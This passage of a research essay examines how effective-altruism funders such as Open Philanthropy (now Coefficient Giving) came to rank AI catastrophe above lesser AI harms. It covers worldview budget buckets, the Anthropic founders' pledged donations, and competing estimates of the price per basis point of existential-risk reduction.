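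| Existential risk: 20% likely to have an effect, which is 55% likely to be good | 13 | −8 | −13 | 2.5 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 | 16 to 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, with a low weight on hens' welfare | 73 | 50 | 40 | 79 |

The first two projects have almost the same expected value, because the second reduces risk by more when it works. For a donor who is even slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm, the first is still worth funding, but the second is worse than keeping the money. Under these rules, doubt about whether a project helps or harms therefore matters more than the size of its effect. The value of bednets and cage-free campaigns hardly changes, since they are likely to do some good and unlikely to do much harm.

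In the last column of Duffy's figures, the first project falls from ten times as good as malaria nets to about level with them. This is puzzling because she writes that aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work more valuable relative to the alternatives, as the squaring example would suggest. All her inputs are hypothetical, and she points out that some of them favour existential risk work. For instance, she assumes that every project helps in expectation and that a project that backfires does less harm than the good it would have done if it had succeeded.

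Donors also probably shouldn't care so much about whether their own money made the difference. Imagine a thousand independent projects, each with a 55% chance of doing some good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. A cautious donor would reject each one, although together they would be about 99.9% likely to do more good than harm. This is a strong argument against judging grants one at a time, but it requires the projects to succeed or fail separately. If safety research as a whole has been speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI, most of the grants fail together, and funding a thousand of them doesn't protect against doing harm overall.

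## How donors turned the argument into budgets

In 2016, with these disputes among philosophers still unsettled, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI a priority and decided how to act on several conflicting moral views at once. By January 2018 it had a rough plan for dividing Good Ventures' money, with the largest share going to work meant to benefit the far future.

### The case for AI in 2016

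Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much is at stake, how little others are doing about it, and how far money can help. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that AI was exceptionally important, highly neglected and tractable enough to be worth a try.

His argument centred on transformative AI, which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He expected the results to be good on the whole but feared misuse by dictators or terrorists, and accidents in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He thought the possible damage was large enough to justify the work, even though he did not think a catastrophic accident was likely.

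Very little of Karnofsky's argument depends on the far future. He came closest to invoking it when he wrote that misuse could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world as a whole". The body of the post doesn't estimate how many people might live later or argue that their lives count. Arguably, he didn't need to do either. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of killing everyone (the 1% is an illustration, not his figure). The expected toll among people already alive would be 8 million deaths.

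Karnofsky considered the risks neglected because he knew of only a few organisations working to reduce them, most of them connected to effective altruism. The one private funder of comparable size, Elon Musk, had turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away. Few projects were ready for funding, so the "bet" he announced that year consisted mainly of senior staff time.

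The same post ranked lesser harms below catastrophe. Karnofsky expected to put less effort into job losses and inequality because they would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, their worst case was less extreme, and they already received somewhat more attention from others. He called surveillance, drones and the automation of policing potentially very important. But he thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, and saw the nearer problems partly as a way for policy experts to start thinking about the larger ones. He added that these priorities could easily change.

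Open Philanthropy ranked AI catastrophe above lesser AI harms because it considered catastrophe more severe and more neglected. It did this well over a year before it planned a budget for the far future.

### Backing several worldviews at once

AI competed with many other causes for the money, and the case for each rested on beliefs that evidence was unlikely to settle. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The set includes moral beliefs, factual beliefs and views about how to handle uncertainty.

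Its clearest example compared malaria nets with campaigns against cages for hens. At the time, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared about 200 hens for every dollar, and if each hen gains two years that are 25% better, the equivalent of a year of hen life costs one cent. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good as nets for a donor who values a hen's year as much as a person's, 100 times as good for one who values it a hundredth as much, and worthless for one who thinks hens don't matter. Only a narrow range of values makes the two causes roughly equal, so a donor who follows a single best guess ends up giving everything to one of them.

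Open Philanthropy decided to put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. Its expected-value argument for doing so relied on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk or farm animal welfare would achieve only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews offers grants five times as good as each of the other nine, spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10.

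The conclusion changes if the best worldview is far better than the others. If it is k times as good, spreading the money achieves k + 9 units and concentrating it achieves 2k, so concentrating achieves more when k is above 9. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets, so giving everything to AI safety achieves 8,000 units, against 4,009 for spreading the money. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of broadly similar value, and said he tended to think the plausible ones met that condition. A donor who takes the astronomical estimates literally can't use this argument for diversifying.

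His argument from fairness applies even when the values differ. People with different values could agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich, each promising to support the others' causes if the money comes to them. Under the same assumption about returns, someone who spreads a fortune over ten causes still achieves half as much for their own cause as they would by spending it all there, and the other nine people gain a great deal.

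There were also practical reasons to spread money across causes. Staff with experience in several causes could change direction if the organisation changed its mind, and they could advise donors with different views on how much chickens or the far future matter. A funder that makes only long-shot bets may never have a success, and then it cannot tell whether it is choosing badly or is just unlucky. Karnofsky did not think these reasons applied to someone giving $100,000 a year.

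At this stage the organisation did not assign fixed shares of its budget to causes. It roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people, and relied on judgment where it could not make that comparison. It would fund "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected but looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere, so its view of a cause could decide whether a grant was funded.

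### The plan of January 2018

The next step was to divide the capital into buckets, each assigned to one worldview, and to judge the grants in each bucket only by that worldview's standard. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend the shares in the table but warned that they could still change a great deal. The funders of Good Ventures had the final say.

| Bucket | Expected share | How it would judge a grant | Likely uses |
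|---|---|---|---|
| "Long-termist" | At least 50% | By how far it improves the odds of a good long-run outcome for civilisation | AI risk, pandemics, peace between major powers |
| Near-termist, counting animals | Substantial, size undecided | By good done over a few decades, with most fish, birds and mammals counting for at least 1% of a human | Farm animal welfare |
| Near-termist, counting only people | Undecided | By good done for people over a few decades | Undecided |
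| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% | By how many people it helps and how much, without exotic or speculative claims | GiveWell's recommendations |
| Policy and scientific research | At least $50 million a year each | Partly by the expertise and contacts it builds | Could overlap with the other buckets |

The majority share did not come from a firm belief in the total view. Karnofsky still felt that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it possible for more people to exist. But he thought there was a good chance, well above 10%, that he would eventually change his mind and value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as much as a count of present lives suggests. Even a 10% chance of a trillionfold increase multiplies the expected value by a hundred billion, so on an ordinary calculation that possibility alone would have directed the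 whole budget to preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy expected that a single common measure would commit it almost entirely to something like the long-termist view, and it used the buckets partly to prevent that.

Open Philanthropy meant to weigh how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what its supporters might have agreed to in a negotiation. For example, near-termists could promise long-termists extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century turned out to be high, in return for extra money if it turned out to be low. Open Philanthropy thought it had found unusually good and neglected opportunities to reduce such risks, so the long-termists would have received the extra money.

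The 10% for straightforward charity had a different origin. Karnofsky said he would be uncomfortable giving billions to speculative projects and next to nothing to proven ways of helping the poor. Moskovitz and Tuna, who sat on the organisation's board, shared this intuition, though not all board members shared his reasons. Their agreement is one of the few public signs of how the couple thought the money should be divided. For 2017, the rule led to a $75 million grant to GiveWell's top charities.

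### How lesser AI harms fared in each bucket

Under this system, a grant has to do more good per dollar than the last dollar its own bucket would otherwise spend. Suppose a $10 million programme would protect 50,000 people from losing their savings to criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice.

The long-termist bucket is for work that improves humanity's prospects over the very long run, and the programme almost certainly doesn't do that. Even if each of the 50,000 were generously counted as a life saved, they would be 50,000 out of a hundred trillion future people, equivalent to cutting existential risk by 0.000005 basis points. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious rate, $10 million of AI safety work cuts it by 0.001 basis points, 200 times as much.

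Longtermist funding can in principle still cover lesser harms. Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy analyst who described its longtermist side as leaning into total utilitarianism, once listed that side's aims as preventing extinction, preventing other existential catastrophes, and turning futures that would have been merely okay into very good ones. She expected a meaningful part of its impact to come from each, but she was unsure how to weight them, partly because it is unclear whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. In practice, grantmakers did not separate these aims finely, because the same pandemic grant might prevent either a collapse or extinction. On her account, longtermist funding could address any harm with a lasting effect, such as surveillance software that helps a government make itself impossible to remove, but not wrongful arrests or emptied bank accounts, however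 many there were.

The near-term buckets had no such requirement, so they could have taken up these harms. None of the documents from 2016 and 2018 explains why they didn't, so the reason has to be inferred from what else the money could have funded. In the bucket for people alive now, the alternative was malaria nets. Spending $10 million on nets saves 2,500 lives, so the fraud programme matches them only if protecting one person's savings is worth a twentieth of a life. That might be true of a pensioner who would lose everything, but probably not of most victims, who tend to live in much richer countries than people at risk of malaria.

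Competing for money with campaigns against cages for hens would have been harder still. One of the 2018 plan's hypothetical examples counts a year of chicken life as 0.5% of a human year, and at that rate those campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. The money for straightforward charity went to GiveWell by default.

The remaining option is the policy programme, which seems the natural place for work on rules for face recognition or automated hiring. Open Philanthropy was already funding criminal justice reform in the United States, which could have covered wrongful arrests caused by face recognition. But it preferred to stay in causes where it had staff and contacts, and it thought that becoming a major funder in a new policy area could cost about $20 million a year. Its staff who knew about AI worked mostly on catastrophic risks. Karnofsky thought job losses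 were somewhat less neglected, and he may have thought the same of other present harms. Far fewer people used chatbots and similar AI systems in 2018 than do now, so there were fewer of these harms to address, but that reason no longer applies.

AI catastrophe had an advantage over lesser harms because it could qualify in more than one funding bucket. According to the 2018 plan, some work on global catastrophic risks might be justified by its benefits to the present generation alone.

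Separate budgets also allow quick decisions. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It did so twelve days after the first conversation, which would have been difficult if it had first had to compare funding the institute with buying malaria nets.

### The other funds' stated purposes

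Other funders set up whole funds for the far future, so they did not need buckets. The Long-Term Future Fund aimed to improve civilisation's long-term course, mainly by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. The FTX Future Fund had a similar aim but broader interests, including economic growth and space governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's statement of purpose also refers to humanity's long-term prospects, though its newer tracks for freedom and fairness leave more room for work on harms to people alive now.

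In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and started a Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund's main purpose is to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI. It plans to give only a small minority of its grants to the more distinctively longtermist interests, flourishing futures and digital sentience.

### Did longtermism produce the ranking?

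Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan is the best evidence that longtermism influenced its funding. It intended to judge the use of at least half its capital by a standard that only lasting effects could meet, and it gave longtermist reasons for this. But the plan came after the decision to work on AI, and Karnofsky mostly describes other influences in his account of how he reached that decision.

He tells the story in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). From 2007 on, he met people who would later join the effective altruism movement. They pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and told him that AI was especially important, but for years he was unpersuaded. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone. He assumed that computer scientists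 had good reasons for ignoring its warnings but weren't bothering to state them.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had not thought much about the risk from AI and had no counterarguments. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI, received a good deal of praise, though Karnofsky had expected researchers to ignore or pan it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. By early 2015 he considered the risk real, and during that year he also came to think that transformative AI might arrive much sooner than he had assumed.

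He had known the longtermist argument for years before he acted on AI, and the main change in between was in his beliefs about AI and about the experts. Longtermism may also have contributed, because by January 2018 he was giving much more weight to the long-term future than he had a few years earlier. His ethics and his forecasts were moving in the same direction at roughly the same time.

Timelines, meaning beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, affected how high AI ranked. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that if he had seen a negligible chance of transformative AI within twenty years, he would still have made AI a focus area but would not have given it such priority. Timelines also explain the recent growth in funding better than philosophy does. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and the arguments about future people did not become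 that much more convincing in those two years. Coefficient Giving gives short timelines as a reason for its urgency, though it says most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

Not all of that growth reflects a preference for AI, either. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, though it considers the increase temporary.

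However, shorter timelines do not explain why donors rank catastrophe above lesser harms. If powerful AI is coming in three years, so are the fraud and unemployment it may cause. Neglectedness explains this ranking somewhat better. It gave Open Philanthropy a reason in 2016 to prioritize accidents and misuse over job losses, but that reason is weaker now that donors give much more to AI safety.

Critics tend to favour personal networks as the explanation. In the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky says he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a member of the organisation's staff whose thesis on the far future helped establish longtermism. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence. People aren't good judges of what influences them, and he separately admitted a risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber".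 Open Philanthropy tried to check by requesting conversations with 35 AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 of them when he wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were sceptics declined to talk.

The network probably mattered most through what it had already built, so longtermism could shape the budgets even of donors who rejected it. Much of the early attention to AI risk came from people in or near effective altruism, many of whom cared about the far future. A donor looking for AI safety projects in 2016 who cared only about people alive today would have found organisations and researchers whom longtermists had brought together.

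Karnofsky believed that concern for people alive now could also have put AI catastrophe near the top of funders' priorities. But if only people alive now count, a virus that kills 200 million people is a fortieth as bad as extinction, and preventing it could easily be the better use of money. It is a few millionths as bad only if the far future counts too. If longtermism had dictated individual grants, funders would probably have avoided work that helps only with recoverable disasters. We can't tell clearly from the record whether they did, because most grants against pandemics or dangerous AI help with both recoverable disasters and extinction.

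Most likely, beliefs about AI made catastrophe a priority, and longtermism then determined what share of funding to reserve for preventing it and how to judge that spending. Without longtermism, Open Philanthropy would probably still have funded AI safety, but it seems less likely that it would have planned to set aside half its capital for grants that would not be weighed against malaria nets.

Arguments can explain these decisions only in part, because the documents record the reasons that staff gave, while Good Ventures' owners made the decisions. The owners also have preferences of their own. By late 2024 Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, a restriction that does not follow from any theory of the far future.

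Coefficient Giving's vocabulary has changed as well. Staff came to describe the longtermist side's work as reducing "global catastrophic risks", a phrase already in use in 2016 that also covers disasters humanity would recover from. The organisation's September 2026 account of its growth does not mention longtermism at all. That may reflect a change of belief, caution about a word that Bankman-Fried's downfall had damaged, or convenience. A funder that expects AI to transform the world within a few years can defend most of the same grants to longtermists and to everyone else, so it has little to gain from arguing about population ethics.

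### The Anthropic fortunes

Moskovitz and Tuna may soon be joined by much richer donors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

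Employees and the company itself have made large commitments too. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026) passes on an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch:

| Source | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion |
| Company shares to match those pledges | $53 billion |

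The company gives three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one share for each that a newer employee donates. The founders are also employees, so adding their $112 billion to this total might count some shares twice.

Much of the money may never arrive. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026) points out that the founders' promises are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. Within a week of the listing, the shares had fallen below the offer price and Anthropic was worth a little over $1 trillion, which would cut the value of the founders' pledge by up to a third. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some of the donations will probably go into accounts that let donors claim the tax benefit now and choose charities later.

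Less is known about what these people want to fund. Effective altruism has a following at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The Amodeis have nonetheless distanced themselves from the movement. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to groups connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research.

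Few people have made visible commitments. The workforce now numbers 5,300, while more than 60 current and former employees have taken the 10% pledge and nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Early employees may hold far more stock than recent ones, so a small group could still control much of the giving. But the pledge doesn't commit anyone to longtermism, and someone who takes it can donate the full amount to malaria nets.

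The first sums that Anthropic and its founders have announced do not fit the ranking well. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Karnofsky ranked job losses below accidents and misuse in 2016. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (2026), the fund may also pay communities directly if automation hits them hardest. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. These decisions are early, and a company choosing causes for its own fund has to consider its reputation, so they are weak evidence of what the founders and employees will do with their own shares.

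These donors also have a conflict of interest, which Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to reduce in their own case by giving up their personal stake. Someone whose fortune consists of Anthropic shares could sincerely put extinction first and still favor safety research that the company can use over a campaign to halt AI development. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI are unlikely to get much of the money. Karnofsky has raised the related problem that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to non-profits that might one day review the company's safety claims.

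## What funders would pay for one basis point less existential risk

A funder's funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. For work on existential risk, some grantmakers and researchers have tried to express the bar in dollars per basis point of reduction in risk. Their answers range from about $1 million to tens of billions of dollars, partly because they were answering different questions.

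### Why dollars per basis point

A price per basis point lets people compare projects without first agreeing on how many people will live in the future. A grantmaker who expects a hundred trillion future people and one who expects 10²⁴ will disagree enormously about the value of preventing extinction, but both would rather remove a basis point for $50 million than for $500 million. They still need similar views about how long the danger will last, because that affects how much of the total risk a project removes.

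Funders can also use a price to rule out whole causes quickly. Linch Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, had this use in mind when he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021 how much money they would trade for one basis point. Ord put the risk from asteroids over the next century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. A funder who pays up to $100 million per basis point would therefore pay up to $1 million to remove that risk completely, and up to $1 billion to remove the risk from climate change, which Ord put at about one in a thousand.

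A researcher at SoGive, a charity evaluator that was trying to set its own funding bar, argued that a bar helps a funder decide when to stop spending and save the rest for better projects later, and gave Open Philanthropy's last-dollar standard as an example. The researcher was replying to a reader who suggested that a funder could instead rank its options and pay for the best ones until the money ran out.

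When funders count in absolute basis points, the value of reducing one risk depends on the size of the others. Suppose a project could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from pandemics. If there is no other risk, the project removes 100 basis points. If AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone later, it removes 75. If that chance is 99%, it removes only one, because total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%. People who are very worried about AI will therefore find pandemic work more expensive per basis point, even if they agree with everyone else about how much it reduces pandemic risk.

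### Three prices that people confuse

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks much of the discussion has confused three quantities: what a reduction in risk is worth, the price at which it beats global health grants, and the lowest price at which anyone can buy it. He distinguishes them in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which he wrote for SoGive a few years before publishing it.

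American government agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and avoiding a chance of one basis point (0.01%) is worth $1,000. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion. The economist Charles Jones used this kind of reasoning to ask how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk from AI. According to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a post about his results, the answer is 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024, even if only people alive now count. The post puts that spending at just over $100 million, which must be too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year, but Jones's answer would still be vastly more than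 anyone spends.

A comment on the same post objects that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million. This is the relevant comparison for a donor. With $4 billion, GiveWell's charities could prevent 800,000 deaths, which equals the expected deaths among people alive now from one basis point of extinction risk. The forum user Khorton answered Zhang's question this way and got $3.5 billion, using a population of 7 billion. Sempere's answer at the time also counted future people, discounted at 5% a year, and came to at least $70 billion. With a hundred trillion future people, no discount and $4,000 per life, the break-even price would be $40 trillion, or about five months of the world's economic output.

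Nobody should pay $40 trillion to reduce existential risk by one basis point when $100 million would do it. Sempere illustrates this with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him because it made him happier and more productive. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. A funder choosing among projects that reduce existential risk likewise needs to know the market price.

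Confusing these prices could be expensive. A funder with $10 billion that accepted any project cheaper than Khorton's $3.5 billion per basis point might reduce existential risk by only three basis points. If enough projects were available at $100 million per basis point, the same money could reduce it by a hundred basis points.

The table groups the main estimates by question. "Break-even" means the price at which a project does as much good as global health grants.

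| Estimate | Price per basis point | Method | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2021 | $20 billion | Research into faster responses to new pathogens | Market price, deliberately cautious |
| Zhang, November 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | Judgment about current and future grants | Market price |
| Khorton, replying to Zhang | $3.5 billion | Present lives at $5,000 each | Break-even |
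| Sempere, replying to Zhang | Over $70 billion | Present and discounted future lives | Break-even |
| Another reply to Zhang | $34 million to $340 million | Backwards from a claim about the Long-Term Future Fund | Market price, on borrowed evidence |
| Duffy, 2023 | About $670 million | Ten times as much good as malaria nets, counting the next 120 to 180 years | Stricter than break-even |
| Sempere, published 2026 | $5.4 million | All available funding divided by all the risk | Ambitious target |
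| Sempere, published 2026 | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Cost of the AI safety community divided by the risk it has removed | Market price |
| Sempere, published 2026 | $3 billion | Largest effort humanity could organise | Ceiling |

### Where the estimates come from

The table's only figure from a large funder comes from Ajeya Cotra's January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said Open Philanthropy had arrived at roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Its staff were confident that the near-termist side could spend the whole fortune well, and they wanted to know whether the longtermist side could too. They looked at research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, apparently because it seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. They also aimed for a conservative answer, and Cotra said AI risk looked more cost-effective. The estimate is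 therefore a lower bound on how much good longtermist money could do, and the organisation would have expected to find ways to reduce risk for less. At $20 billion per basis point, saving each present life would cost $25,000, so the research would be more cost-effective than malaria nets only for a donor who also counts future people.

Zhang described his answer as a set of rules. He would fund a project that removed a basis point of existential risk for $100 million if the estimate was resilient, and would probably go up to $300 million if the project was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned against funding the project but would pay for more research into it, partly because richer donors might turn up later. He would refuse at prices far above $10 billion. He had started from a project that people in the field once rejected but now supported, despite having learned little new about it, and worked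 out what price their change of mind implied.

In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that these figures were "relatively off-the-cuff" and that the true price was probably higher. He worried that other people would build on them, and some already had. According to Sempere, one researcher used Zhang's estimate to derive prices for a long list of activities. SoGive tentatively adopted the median of the published answers, about $1 billion or £750 million, as its own standard. Agreement among these figures is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

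The reply that gave an estimate of $34 million to $340 million started from a claim by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. If $4,250 saves one life through global health, it saves the equivalent of 10 to 100 through the Long-Term Future Fund, so preventing 800,000 deaths would cost between $34 million and $340 million. The respondent called this the wrong method, and rightly, because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it is supposed to find. It also counts only present lives, so if Todd's multiple already included the value of future generations, the true price per basis point would be higher.

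Other respondents used better tests. One first thought that $50 million of well-directed money could reduce risk by a basis point, but cut his figure to $25 million after asking himself whether he would let that much longtermist funding disappear in exchange for that reduction. Another guessed that existential risk over the next century was 10% with the effective altruism movement's $50 billion and would be 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion, which gives $154 million per basis point. He put the risk at 17% if the movement lost all $50 billion, which gives an average of only about $71 million. The average is lower because of diminishing returns, and a funder deciding on its next grant needs the higher figure.

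### Sempere's target, ceiling and benchmark

Sempere's $5.4 million per basis point is a target for funders. He assumes that donors concerned with existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion, that total risk is 7% to 30% over roughly the next century, and that spending all the money to eliminate the risk would be a good outcome. Dividing the midpoints, $9 billion by 18.5 percentage points, gives $4.9 million per basis point, close to the average of his simulations. He would eagerly fund anything that cheap, but the calculation is not evidence that such projects exist. The target also changes with donors' wealth. If half of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders pledged, valued at the offer price, were added to the $9 billion, the target would rise to about $35 million, even if no project had improved.

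Sempere sets the ceiling by imagining that humanity puts 10 to 100 million people to work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, to cut a risk from 100% to zero. That costs around $3 billion per basis point. He argues that a funder should reject any project that costs more, because it couldn't solve the problem even with the whole world's help.

This works for a threat that is nearly certain to kill everyone, but not for a smaller one. A 1% risk contains only 100 basis points, so even at $10 billion each, the world could remove all of it for $1 trillion, about 1% of a year's output. The $3 billion ceiling is also less exact than it looks. It is the median of Sempere's simulations, but the $5.4 million target is a mean, and the mean for the ceiling is $6.6 billion.

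His benchmark for technical AI safety research divides the community's total cost by the amount it has reduced existential risk. He assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have each worked in the field for three to seven years so far, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and have together lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. He leaves out any harm they have done. SoGive's editors suspected that the community could have removed more risk than he assumes, with fewer people and shorter careers, but at a higher cost per person.

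The result of the simulations behind this benchmark depends heavily on the choice of average. Sempere reports a median of $27 million per basis point and a mean of $94 billion. The mean is so high because in some simulations the community has removed almost no risk, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. A donor with a fixed sum to spend should instead average the number of basis points each million dollars buys. That average is 0.136, or one basis point for about $7 million.

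Sempere also derives a cost per basis point from the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, but he seems to have made a mistake. He describes the defaults as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and concludes that a basis point costs $1.6 million to $4 million. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so each would cost $133 million to $333 million, about 80 times as much.

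Even the corrected price may be too low. Rethink Priorities explains in its introduction to the model that the model measures the proportional reduction in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a share of the existing risk, and that risk is 20%, the reduction is only 12 basis points and each costs $670 million to $1.7 billion. The organisation warns that the model is an "inadequate tool for definitive comparisons". When the model allows for a long future, 150,000 simulations are too few to show whether a project's expected value is positive or negative, and the answer becomes stable only after billions of simulations.

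### What one more researcher buys

A model that appeared on the Forum in September 2023 starts from a single researcher. It counts in microdooms, each a millionth of absolute existential risk, so a hundred of them make a basis point. The model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk from AI by 20 percentage points and that every doubling of the workforce helps equally. With n people, the total reduction is

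20% × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

When the field has 350 people, one more adds

20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00496%

or just under 50 microdooms, about half a basis point.

The AI safety field has since grown to about 1,100 people, roughly 600 of them in technical research, according to a count from September 2025. The next person to join averts about 16 microdooms if everyone in the field is counted, or 29 if only technical researchers are.

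Under the logarithmic model, going from one researcher to two is as valuable as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The model also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered existential risk by ten percentage points, five times the most that Sempere thought plausible for the whole community. Its creator called it extremely naive and offered two alternatives. In the first, growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk linearly by ten percentage points, so each added person averts about 10 microdooms. In the second, the existing 350 have already lowered it by ten points, but a tenth of them did 90% of the good, so the average is 286 microdooms per person and the typical researcher averts 31. A funder's price would then depend mostly on whether it could recognise the best people in advance.

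In 2026, a University of Pennsylvania freshman choosing a career published a much more cautious calculator, built with heavy help from an AI model. It starts from a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of that risk. The student would work for only 3.6 years before AI made the career obsolete around 2033, would produce less than a senior researcher, and would have a 30% chance of doing work that nobody else would have done. The calculation includes about 90 billion people at stake, counting future generations. It values the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. Because such donations lose some value if powerful AI is coming soon, the student would have to give $5.1 million a year to do as much good.

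At the student's $4,000 per life, $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives. Dividing that by 90 billion gives a reduction in catastrophe risk of about 0.04 in a million. The calculator treats half of such catastrophes as permanent, so the reduction in existential risk is 0.02 microdooms. That is hundreds of times less than the logarithmic model's estimate for a field of the same size.

The 0.75% was an error. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Changing this one input makes the career 33 times as valuable. The student left the article up with a correction and a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

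The table shows these results as prices, assuming a researcher costs $100,000 a year for five years, or 3.6 years for the student.

| Model | Microdooms per career | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 350 people in the field | 50 | $1 million |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 16 | $3 million |
| Straight line | 10 | $5 million |
| Unequal talent, average researcher | 286 | $170,000 |
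| Unequal talent, typical researcher | 31 | $1.6 million |
| Student's calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.02 | $1.9 billion |
| Student's calculator, 25% risk | 0.6 | $57 million |

### Why the prices are so far apart

Separating the three kinds of price explains the largest figures, but market prices alone still differ by a factor of more than 1,000. One of SoGive's readers thought work on slowing down AI could cost as little as $1 million per basis point, while Cotra's cautious figure is $20 billion.

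Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how large the risk is. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, removing one basis point costs $2.6 billion by the superforecasters' estimate and $330 million by the experts'. If nearly all of the summit's 25% comes from AI, it costs about $40 million.

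The 1% is also a guess, and estimates of what safety work achieves vary even more. Sempere's range for the risk removed by the AI safety community runs from 0.01% to 2%, a factor of 200. Nobody has observed either quantity, and a longer calculation still depends on both, though it may look more scientific.

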